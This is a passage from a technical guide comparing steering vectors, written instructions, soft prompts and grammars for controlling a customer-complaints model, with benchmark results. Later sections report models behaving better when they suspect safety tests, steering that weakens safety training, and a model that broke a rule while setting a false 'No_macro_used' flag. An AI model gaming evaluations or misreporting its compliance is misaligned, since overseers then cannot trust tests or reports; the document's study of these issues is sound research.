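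Both explanations are probably right, but at different steering strengths. Ong and colleagues excluded strengths that broke the text, so their matrix would miss much of the general disturbance. Random vectors may also underestimate this disturbance. According to *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), disturbing some directions does much more damage than disturbing others, and a random vector may largely miss the more sensitive directions.

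The right fix depends on which problem the desk has. If the vector carries coldness along with formality, lowering the strength will reduce both, so the desk needs different pairs or another method. If the replies are only incoherent, a lower strength or a method that controls the length of the activations may be enough.

### What to measure before use

The desk should compare steered and unsteered replies to the same messages, using the layer and strength it plans to use:

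| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Agreement and d′ on pairs not used to build the vector | Differences that cancel out, or groups that overlap |
| Change in formality for each message | Many reversals, or reversals concentrated in one type of complaint |
| Length, warmth, accuracy about refunds, admission of uncertainty | A change large enough for customers to notice |
| Refusals and agreement with false claims | Any clear change for the worse |
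| Coherence of complete replies | A decline, even if benchmark scores hold up |
| The same tests with random vectors of equal length | Similar damage, which suggests general disturbance |

*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that drops in knowledge or fluency scores did not predict when steered text would become incoherent, so coherence needs a separate test. Text also became incoherent sooner when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed one, which is relevant to the desk because it wants to amplify formality.

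The prompts must include situations where each side effect could appear. Polite delivery queries can't show whether the model has become too ready to agree with an angry customer who is wrong. For this reason, Ong and colleagues used six kinds of prompt, including emotional complaints and borderline harmful requests.

Counting reversals requires several replies per message, both with and without the vector. Sampling alone makes replies vary in formality, so a single pair can look like a reversal even when the vector had no effect. With 200 messages and a true reversal rate of 10 per cent, the estimate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, provided there are enough replies to classify each message correctly.

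Testing for many side effects also produces false alarms. If the desk checks 20 behaviours at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it should expect one apparent side effect on average, even from a vector that has none. Before rejecting the vector, it can use new messages to retest the behaviours that seem to have changed.

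## Steering vectors and written instructions on the same tasks

The complaints desk already has a written instruction, so a steering vector is worth the extra work only if it does better on the same messages. Researchers had no common benchmark for comparing the two until Wu and colleagues published AxBench in January 2025.

### Five hundred concepts

AxBench tests whether a model can answer an ordinary question while bringing a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer. The 500 concepts come from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The researchers built their steering vectors from these examples and had a language model write a prompt for each concept to serve as the written instruction.

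They tried each vector at 14 strengths on ten questions, using five questions to choose the strength and the other five to score it. The table gives the overall score from 0 to 2, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. Each figure is an average over two test sets, built around different layers of the model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
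| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe weights | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Instructions worked much better in the larger model, while the vectors barely improved. A vector that detected a concept well could still be poor at making the model produce it. Probes ranked a passage containing the concept above one without it 94 per cent of the time, yet they came last in this table.

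This task is probably harder for vectors than the desk's would be, because many of the concepts had nothing to do with the question. Steering more strongly towards the concept therefore took the answer further off topic, and relevance fell steadily with every vector the researchers used. A formal tone doesn't compete with a reply's content in this way. Still, the same conflict arose with written instructions, which balanced the concept and the question better.

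Wu and colleagues attribute some of the poor autoencoder results to feature labels that described particular tokens instead of broader ideas. But even the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected more carefully only came close to LoRA, which scored little more than half as high as an instruction on the 9B model. In July 2025, *On representation steering* reported that newer methods had narrowed the gap with instructions but not closed it.

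### Counting more of the side effects

AxBench measures only two side effects, relevance and fluency. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures eleven on the same two Gemma models. Of its other four metrics, one measures the target effect, and three measure how well that effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples. SteerScope compares 23 methods: 19 that change activations, two kinds of written instruction, LoRA and full fine-tuning.

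Besides relevance and fluency, the side effects cover general knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, mathematics and instruction-following. Two more metrics measure social bias, and another two measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. The composite score puts them all on one scale:

composite = average over the eleven metrics of (deterioration / range of the metric).

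In both models, no activation method had a larger target effect than the tailored instruction without also having larger composite side effects. The strongest alternative to the instruction was all-layer PSR, a method trained to imitate an instruction's effect on the activations. On the 9B model, it raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points on the two-point scale, with a composite deterioration of 0.12. On the 2B model, the figures were 1.20 and 0.11.

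A composite of 0.12 means that the metrics got worse by an average of 12 per cent of their range, though a few may account for most of the decline.

The next table covers 50 of the concepts on the 9B model, with English questions. All changes are relative to the model without any control.

| Method | Gain in expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
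| Tailored instruction | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed sentence | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| All-layer PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Single-layer PSR | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Average difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

All-layer PSR has the best overall score here, so it would rank first by AxBench's criteria. Its effect is stronger, but it also does more damage, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how strong an effect the user needs. The simple average difference is worse than the instruction on both counts, with less than half the effect and about ten times the loss of relevance.

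The composite weights every metric equally, which few users would do. To check how much this matters, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no other method beat the tailored instruction on both target effect and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. A user who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a vector that beats the instruction on both the target effect and those side effects.

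On the 2B model, some vectors slightly raised accuracy on general knowledge questions at low strength, though they weren't meant to affect it. Reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the effect depended on the concept and didn't come from small disturbances in general.

An instruction also needs no training data. With only 24 labelled examples per concept, all-layer PSR improved the 9B model's overall score by 0.91, while the tailored instruction improved it by 1.06. Average differences lost relatively little with few examples, but their gains were smaller to begin with.

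These results come from two models released in 2024, both far smaller than the models most companies now use. In AxBench, instructions improved more with model size than vectors did, so their advantage may be even greater in a large model, but neither benchmark tested one. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, which were limited to 128 tokens, and the only human check on its scores was the small one from AxBench. Yang and colleagues also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which may suit some methods better than others.

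### What an instruction does to the activations

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked inside the model for the reason that instructions do so well. They took a reply that a model had written under an instruction and ran it through the model twice, once with the instruction in front and once without. Since the reply is identical in both runs, any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. At reply token i, the difference is

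d(i) = h(i) with the instruction − h(i) without it.

An ordinary steering vector adds the same α·v at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, an instruction to flatter the user changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The strong changes tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards flattery or away from it.

At the complaints desk, such a point might be the start of an apology, where the model could write "Sorry about that" or "We regret the inconvenience". Once it has written "We regret the", it needs little further steering to stay formal. A constant vector keeps steering it anyway, which may be one reason it does more damage.

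The pattern also varied by layer, and in some layers the instruction had almost no effect beyond the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for steering was either the last one where the instruction made a large contribution or the one just after it. The desk could use this as a shortcut for choosing a layer to steer.

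### A vector that varies by token

Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, prompt steering replacement or PSR, lets the activation at each token determine how much of the vector to add:

h′(i) = h(i) + α · λ(h(i)) · z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Here z is the steering direction and α is the overall strength. Training sets z, the weights w and the number b. Suppose w is (1, 0), b is −1, and α is 0.5. An activation of (3, 1) gives λ = 2, so the software adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 times z. An activation of (0.5, 2) gives λ = max(0, −0.5) = 0, so the software adds nothing.

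The researchers train PSR by adjusting these numbers until the steered activations are as close as possible to those the instruction produces. An alternative is to make the instructed replies more probable, as in ordinary vector training. For most tasks, the researchers discard replies in which the instruction failed or the text was incoherent, so PSR could end up working better than the instruction. PSR has a single-layer version and an all-layer version, which has a separate vector and weights for each layer.

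In one test, they steered three models towards malice, flattery and invented facts, and had a judge rate how strongly the replies showed each trait. To make the comparison fair, they set each vector's strength so that its replies were as coherent as those under an instruction. Scores are out of 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
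| Constant vector trained to imitate, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token clearly helped when steering at a single layer. It made little difference when every layer could be steered, and most of the improvement then came from imitating the instruction throughout the model. Later layers can apparently compensate for a poor initial match. Just after a constant vector was applied at one layer, the activations were further from those under the instruction than they were without steering, but they moved closer in later layers.

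On AxBench, all-layer PSR scored higher than instructions on both the 2B model (0.87 versus 0.73) and the 9B model (1.12 versus 1.08). Its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but their relevance on the 2B model fell from 1.76 to 1.43. SteerScope later found a similar trade-off across a wider set of side effects.

PSR worked less well for instructions about format, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9 per cent of them with the best all-layer version of PSR and 85.7 per cent with written instructions. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction can't specify. For others, training barely brought the activations closer to those produced by the written instruction, which suggests that the instruction's effect doesn't lie along one direction.

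### Both as changes in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a simpler account of how text and vectors relate. It treats the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, for example that it should answer as a particular kind of person. Text in the prompt supplies evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, which is how likely the concept was before any evidence. On the log-odds scale the two simply add up:

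log-odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + c·N^k.

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt, and b is the model's initial leaning. The exponent k is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, c = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples for the behaviour to reach a 50% probability, because the square root of 36 cancels the −6. It needs 16 examples at a steering strength of 1, and only 4 at a strength of 2. Near these thresholds, a slightly longer prompt or slightly stronger steering can change the behaviour abruptly.

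Bigelow, Wurgaft and co-authors tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions. The personas included psychopathy and moral nihilism, which models normally avoid. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona's behaviour became dominant, with a correlation of 0.97.

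The formula fits averages over many questions, and only within a limited range of steering strengths. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. The prompts used worked examples, so the experiments didn't test whether the result also applies to an instruction like "write formally."

A constant addition to the log-odds doesn't necessarily conflict with Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that instructions act unevenly across tokens. The belief experiments measured only a single answer token, but a whole letter has hundreds, and the account doesn't specify how the addition would be distributed among them.

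### Using an instruction and a vector together

If the effects of an instruction and a vector add up, using both should let the desk choose a weaker vector and avoid some of its damage. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested the two together on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights and built vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 pairs of texts.

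In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment about halfway towards fully positive or fully negative. With a matching instruction, a strength of 0.5 was enough. The advantage of adding the instruction shrank at higher strengths. Overall, combining steering with instructions gave the strongest control and, at moderate strengths, the best balance between control and quality.

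Instructions alone hardly affected the quality of the summaries. They gave weaker control than steering in small models, but about the same control in large ones. Steering at strengths above 2 clearly damaged the text. As the strength increased, the model first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news to make a summary more positive, and then repeated words associated with the target. Sentiment vectors caused more inventions than readability vectors. Strong steering did less damage to the text of larger models.

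Combining an instruction with a vector can also get past a model's safety training. At moderate strengths, Llama 3B produced clearly toxic summaries only when the researchers used both. The belief account would predict this, since an instruction and a vector that are each too weak to cross a threshold alone can cross it together.

Heyman and Vandeputte combined single-layer PSR with written format instructions. The table shows the percentage of instructions the model followed, then the coherence of its text out of 100:

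| Model | Instruction alone | Instruction and PSR |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 / 84.6 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 / 88.6 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 / 81.5 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 / 94.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

Compliance rose in every model, but only Gemma-2-9B's output stayed almost as coherent as before. Constrained decoding is still the better tool when a grammar can express the format.

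Feature steering gives similar results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has offered a tool that picks sparse-autoencoder features from a short description such as "be funny". On two Llama models, combining the tool with a plain instruction produced the strongest behaviour, but the text was less coherent than with the instruction alone.

The desk should settle the instruction first, then add the vector at low strength and increase the strength only until the replies are formal enough. It should check the replies for invented details as well as for style.

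### Setting the degree

A steering vector's clearest advantage over a written instruction is its adjustable strength, because the effect of rewording an instruction is hard to predict. In SteerScope, the two instructions for the same concepts raised expression on the 9B model by 1.08 and 1.45 points, and their writer could not have predicted from the wording which would be stronger or by how much.

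How well the dial works depends on the property. Braun and colleagues measured these averages for news summaries by Llama 1B, where a higher complexity score means a text that is harder to read:

| Control | Sentiment | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength −2 | −0.55 | 6.69 |
| Steering, strength −1 | −0.30 | 6.52 |
| Neutral instruction | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
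| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 | 5.40 |
| Instruction for positive sentiment or simple language | 0.27 | 5.00 |
| Instruction for the opposite | −0.30 | 7.19 |

Sentiment rose with each increase in steering strength, but by very unequal amounts. Complexity fell until a strength of 1 and then rose again, and no strength in the table made the text as complex as the instruction did. The desk would have to plot formality against steering strength before relying on the vector, and then use only the range where formality moves in one direction.

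### Safety tests that a model may recognise

Steering can also help when an instruction would defeat its own purpose. Developers test models for harmful behaviour in invented scenarios, and a model may behave better in a scenario it classifies as a likely test than it would in real use. Adding "this is not a test" can make that classification more likely. A steering vector can make it less likely without changing the scenario's text.

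Hua, Qin and colleagues tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. They first trained a model in a harmless habit, which was to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when it was being tested. They also trained it to treat a certain cue as a sure sign of a test. They then steered it with a vector built from the model as it was before this training. The steered model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue was present.

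Anthropic has used steering to counter this kind of suspicion in safety tests of its own models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, includes such tests, as do later cards.

It is less certain that a steered model shows its normal behaviour. Hua, Qin and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained the habit themselves, but nobody has such an answer for a commercial model. If harmful behaviour increases under steering, the vector may have removed the model's test awareness, or it may have weakened refusals as a side effect. Comparing the results with those from random vectors of the same length can rule out general disturbance, but it can't rule out a vector that affects both test awareness and caution.

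It is also hard to interpret a result where steering doesn't change the model's behaviour. Suppose the belief account applies to suspicion of being tested, which its experiments didn't examine, and a scenario gives the model log-odds of 5 that it is in a test. A vector that subtracts 3 lowers the model's belief only from 99 to 88 per cent, so the model may still be behaving well only because it suspects a test.

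Models can sometimes detect steering. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A model that detects steering has more reason to think it is being tested. Testers should therefore search the steered transcripts for remarks about tests or odd thoughts, and run each scenario at several strengths to see whether the behaviour settles.

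## What happens with new inputs, conflicting text and new model versions

The complaints desk chose its controls using single English messages about appliances and one model. Once the controls are in use, a customer may write in Spanish, exchange fifteen messages about one refund or ask the model to ignore its rules. The model will eventually change too.

### Messages in another language

Yang and colleagues included this kind of change in SteerScope. They chose each method's strength on English questions, then kept it for questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Their measure is

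retention = average gain in overall score in the four languages / gain in English.

Each gain is relative to the same model without a control in the same language, so a model's general weakness in Korean doesn't count against the method. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, with the English figure first and the average for the other languages second:

| Method | Gain in expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention |
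|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored instruction | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.98 |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.92 |
| All-layer PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Average difference | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 |

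The average-difference vector brought the concept into the answers as strongly as before, but its overall gain fell by more than half because the answers strayed from the question and read badly.

A likely reason is that the software adds the same vector whatever the language, so the push towards the concept stays the same. Relevance and fluency depend on the rest of the computation, which is more easily disrupted in a small model that is already weaker in Korean. The vector may also favour English words for the concept because it came from English examples. Results for the 9B model fit the first explanation, since a larger model usually handles other languages better. There, the average difference retained 0.88 of its gain, compared with 0.86 for the fixed sentence, 0.95 for the tailored instruction and 0.96 for all-layer PSR. However, the gains themselves differed greatly, falling from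 0.35 to 0.30 for the average difference and from 1.03 to 0.98 for the tailored instruction.

SteerScope doesn't cover soft prompts or grammars. A grammar enforces the same format in every language, but the desk's category names are in English. If a Spanish complaint makes the model favour "entrega", the grammar's mask removes that word and shares its probability among the permitted words, and "delivery" may not be the most likely of them. The desk should list the English names in its prompt and measure accuracy separately for each language.

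### New subjects and different surrounding text

A steering vector can work badly on new subjects if the examples used to build it covered too few subjects. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built vectors for ten concepts from two sets of examples, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic. With the second set, the score of a vector built from averages fell by 46 per cent. That vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, so it mostly represented the topic instead of the concept.

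Their own method compares the activations for the target concept with those for many other concepts. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions where the target's activations stand out. The method's score fell by just 12 per cent. The desk can take a simpler precaution by drawing its formal and informal replies from every kind of complaint. If all the replies concern late deliveries, the vector may add mentions of deliveries to a reply about a noisy dishwasher.

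The text around a question can also affect a steered model's answer. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each steering method, then changed either the role description or the template around multiple-choice questions. They report detailed results for two kinds of vector, two behaviours and four models. In 27 of the 32 comparisons, the probability of the target answer moved by 0.06 or less. Among the other five, a changed role description lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.67 in one case and raised it from 0.75 to 0.86 in another.

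The benchmark's overall result is much worse, with only one of eight combinations of model and method passing its robustness check. That check uses the worst result from any test, and for this behaviour the worst always came from a test that re-encoded the questions. Every steered model then gave the target answer a probability of 46 to 51 per cent, about what guessing between two options would give, probably because the models couldn't decode the questions. The combination that passed had started at only 58 per cent, so falling to chance level was a smaller drop for it than for the others.

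The check also divides the new probability by the old one without subtracting the model's unsteered probability. In Gemma-7B, steering raised the probability of one target answer from 0.66 to 0.80. If a new template removed that effect entirely, the ratio would still be 0.66/0.80 = 0.83, while SteerScope's measure would be 0. The desk should therefore run its model with and without the vector under every new condition. Ding and colleagues didn't test written instructions, so their results don't show whether a vector is more fragile than a written instruction, which is also sensitive to wording.

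The evidence on soft prompts is older and compares them with full fine-tuning. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested them on other kinds of text. On questions from school textbooks, the soft prompts scored 12.5 points higher than full fine-tuning, though the two methods differed little on most other sets. Li and Liang found that prefixes also did better than full fine-tuning on topics absent from the training data. Leaving the weights frozen probably helps, because training can't overwrite what the model has learned about other subjects. Neither result shows how soft prompts compare with good written instructions.

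### Long conversations

A 50-token instruction makes up a fifth of a 250-token input but only 1 per cent of a 5,000-token conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and co-authors in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. Li and co-authors suspected that the instruction receives less attention as other text builds up. A soft prompt at the start of the input has the same problem. Steering software can add its vector at every new token, and a grammar engine computes a new mask at every step, so neither control gets weaker just because the conversation is long.

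*DIAL* (2026) compares an instruction with a form of steering over ten turns. Its method trains a small network that reads an instruction and calculates a change to the model's activations at each token. The researchers joined ten requests into one conversation and specified a concept only once. On a scale from 0 to 2, expression of the concept changed as follows:

| Control | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
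|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Steering at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

Without any control, the score was 0.16, so by the tenth turn the instruction had almost no effect. But most of the drop came between the first and second messages, which is very early for fading attention. The model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request. Repeating the instruction in every message gave a score of 1.27 at turn 10, and adding steering raised it to 1.62. Repetition is easy to automate, so the desk should try that before it builds a vector for long conversations.

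Steering also weakened in conversations, scoring 0.65 lower from the second turn on than when the same requests were asked separately. The network had been trained only on single replies. After the researchers put unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests, the overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, whereas it had previously been 0.75 at turn 10. This change roughly tripled the computation needed for training.

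A system prompt lasts better than an instruction in the first message. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five concepts, with 30 conversations per method. The table gives the percentage of acceptable replies, averaged over the first three turns and then the last three:

| Control | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
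| Average difference | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Their own vector | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

The instruction and the vectors failed in opposite ways. Under the system prompt, the writing stayed fluent but the concept faded. With the average-difference vector, the concept kept appearing at the same rate, but the text fell into loops of repeated phrases. A steered model takes its own earlier replies as input at every turn, so faults can build up, as they did in the endless storm story. The desk would see its replies slowly turn chatty if an instruction faded, but a failing vector would make them useless to customers.

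With so few conversations, the final nine-point gap between the new vector and the system prompt could be due to chance. The collapse of the average difference is far too large to be explained that way.

The subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the activations of Qwen 3 32B in 100 conversations on each subject, with another model playing the user. The activations stayed close to those of the model's normal assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from them when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's self-awareness. The study measured the model's default character, not obedience to an instruction, but its results are a reason for the desk to test long exchanges with distressed customers as well as polite ones.

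Two other studies offer useful methods for such a test. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* separates the effect of length from the effect of pressure by comparing conversations in which the user only writes "Continue" at each turn with ones in which the user pushes for changes that strain the original constraints. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures repetition by counting sentences that closely resemble one from an earlier turn. That count naturally rises as a conversation gets longer, so steered conversations have to be compared with unsteered ones of the same length.

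None of these experiments included a soft prompt. The desk could train one on long conversations or insert it again before each message, but would have to measure whether either helps.

### Text that contradicts the control

A written instruction reaches the model as text, and so does anything that conflicts with it. If the system prompt asks for a formal tone and the customer writes "please drop the stiff language", the model has to weigh one against the other. *Drift No More?* (2025) tests this kind of conflict with an instruction to write three bullet points in a formal academic tone, followed by requests for something slightly more conversational, then for a personal anecdote, and later by stronger requests.

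Input text can't make the model break a grammar's format, because the mask doesn't depend on what the text means. But it can influence the contents. If a customer writes "mark this as urgent", the flag will still be either true or false, but the request may well change which one the model chooses.

Steering lies in between. The customer's words don't change the vector, but they change the activations the software adds it to. In the belief account, the effects of the vector and the customer's words add up in log-odds. If a formal and a chatty reply start out equally likely and the vector adds 3 to the log-odds of a formal one, the probability of a formal reply rises to 95 per cent. If the customer's request then subtracts 5, that probability falls to 12 per cent.

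The best-known evidence that steering holds up better comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering: Robust Behavior Control in LLMs via Steering Target Atoms*. Their method, steering target atoms, starts from sparse-autoencoder features. It keeps those that are active more often and more strongly in safe answers than in unsafe ones, and combines them into a vector. They tested Gemma-2-9B on inputs written to provoke harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of safe answers and the model's accuracy on GSM8K:

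| Control | Safe answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 75.7 |
| Instruction written by a person | 78.7 | 74.8 |
| Instruction written by a model | 75.6 | 75.7 |
| Average difference | 91.5 | 75.2 |
| Steering target atoms | 95.8 | 71.7 |

Even the simple average difference did much better than either instruction, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. The advantage nearly disappeared on a second set of prompts that only sometimes lead to toxic text. The model already answered these safely 97.4 per cent of the time without any control.

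The instructions might have been poor, so the researchers also turned an instruction into a vector. They ran the model with the instruction and with a blank in its place, then used the difference in activations as the vector. It clearly outperformed the instruction it came from. Steering also made the model attend more to the harmful part of the request, which may explain the result.

This is good evidence for one behaviour, but it is less clear whether the result extends to tone or style. The side effects in the table also wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests as well. The robustness is also a risk, because anyone who can change a model's activations may be able to override its safety training.

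A control that stays the same whatever the customer writes isn't always an improvement for the desk. A written instruction can include an exception, such as "stay formal unless the customer asks for plain language". A constant vector can't include that condition, so the desk would need extra software to detect such requests and switch the vector off.

### A new model version

A written instruction works with any model that reads text, so the desk can send the same paragraph to the new version on the first day. The desk still has to rerun its tests, because the best wording for one model is often not the best for another.

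A grammar's rule file also carries over, but the engine has to compile it for the new tokeniser. The old model might have used one token for `","` where the new one uses three, and token number 5,000 may now stand for a different piece of text. An index stored from the old vocabulary would then permit and forbid the wrong tokens. A provider that offers a schema option handles the compiling itself. A desk that runs its own engine should clear any stored compiled grammars and test the new setup on records known to be valid.

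Soft prompts and steering vectors are specific to the model they were made with. A vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a residual stream that is 3,584 numbers wide, so the software will report an error. If the widths match, the vector will load without an error, but it may be meaningless in the new model.

How well a steering vector works on a new model version depends on how the developer made that version. If the developer only trained the old model further, its activations may have changed little. Hua, Qin and colleagues successfully steered a model with a vector they had built before the model's extra training. If the new version was trained from scratch, there is no reason to expect the old vector to work, even if the brand name is the same.

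Settings don't transfer well either, even when strength is measured relative to the length of the activations. *DIAL* trained a separate steering network for each of six models, and the networks learned different kinds of change. In Gemma-2-9B, the network turned the activations but left their length almost the same. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, the network kept about half of the change in length. Towards the end of training, the networks altered between 44 and 70 per cent of token positions.

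Researchers have tried to translate controls between models. For a steering vector, the usual idea is to run the same texts through both models, record the activations h(i) in the old one and g(i) in the new one, and find the matrix M that minimises

the sum over all texts of ‖M·h(i) − g(i)‖².

The translated vector is then M·v. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, learned maps of this general kind and found that translated vectors could still change refusals in the expected direction. For soft prompts, Su and colleagues (2022), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a network to convert prompts from one model to another. The converted prompts worked on tasks similar to those used to train the converter, which seriously limits their use for a desk with an unusual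 task.

The desk will seldom need such a map. Learning one requires running many texts through both models, while the desk can build a new vector from the original contrastive pairs in minutes. A map makes more sense for someone who has hundreds of vectors or has lost the contrastive pairs. A soft prompt takes longer to replace because it needs a new training run, though Su and colleagues found that starting from a converted prompt can shorten the training.

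Along with the vector or soft prompt, the desk should therefore store the pairs, the labelled messages, the test set and the procedure, which it can still use when the model changes.

### The four controls under the four changes

| Control | New language or subject | Long conversation | Contradicting text | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Kept 86 to 100 per cent of its gain in four other languages, depending on the wording and the model | Fades, but repeating it restores much of the effect | Competes with the other text | Carries over, needs retesting |
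| Soft prompt | Matched or beat full fine-tuning on most new kinds of text; no comparison with instructions | Takes up a shrinking share of the input; not tested in these studies | Should compete much as an instruction does; not tested in these studies | Needs retraining |
| Steering vector | Target effect lasts, but relevance and often fluency fall, mostly in the smaller model | Target effect can last while the text breaks down | Beat instructions on safety; little evidence for other behaviours | Needs rebuilding, with a new layer and strength |
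| Grammar | Format holds, but the permitted values may not suit the input | Format holds | Format holds, but text can still sway the contents | Needs recompiling for the new tokeniser |

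## What a reviewer can find out about each control

Suppose the appliance company hires an outside reviewer to find out which controls its complaints desk uses and what they do. The reviewer can inspect each control, test how it changes the model's output, and check the records of how the desk built and ran it. Anyone can read a written instruction, and a programmer can read a grammar. Soft prompts and steering vectors are lists of numbers, so the reviewer needs a description of them in words and must then test whether that description is true.

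### Instructions that a model receives but does not follow

A reviewer who reads the instruction "Reply in a formal tone" learns what the desk wants, but not whether the model complies. The output can also contain a false sign of compliance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used a macro anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, so a reviewer who searched the script for confirmation would have found a false one.

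In another of their tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model always gave one until the researchers added a line of code to the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. It then nearly always gave an even number, though the user still asked for an odd one, and it never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public service, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it is a good reason for the reviewer to ask for everything the model receives, including examples, retrieved documents and any text the provider adds, not only the paragraph the desk regards as its instruction.

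### Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words

A reviewer can read a soft prompt by replacing each of its vectors with the nearest real word, but the word leaves out information that the model uses, because the model computes with the full vector. Software takes the dot product of the vector with every embedding in the model's vocabulary and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose the vocabulary had only two words, "formal" with the embedding (1, 0) and "chatty" with (0, 1). A trained vector of (0.9, 0.8) has dot products of 0.9 and 0.8, so it reads as "formal", although it is nearly as close to "chatty". A vector of (0.9, −5) also reads as "formal", although it is far from both words.

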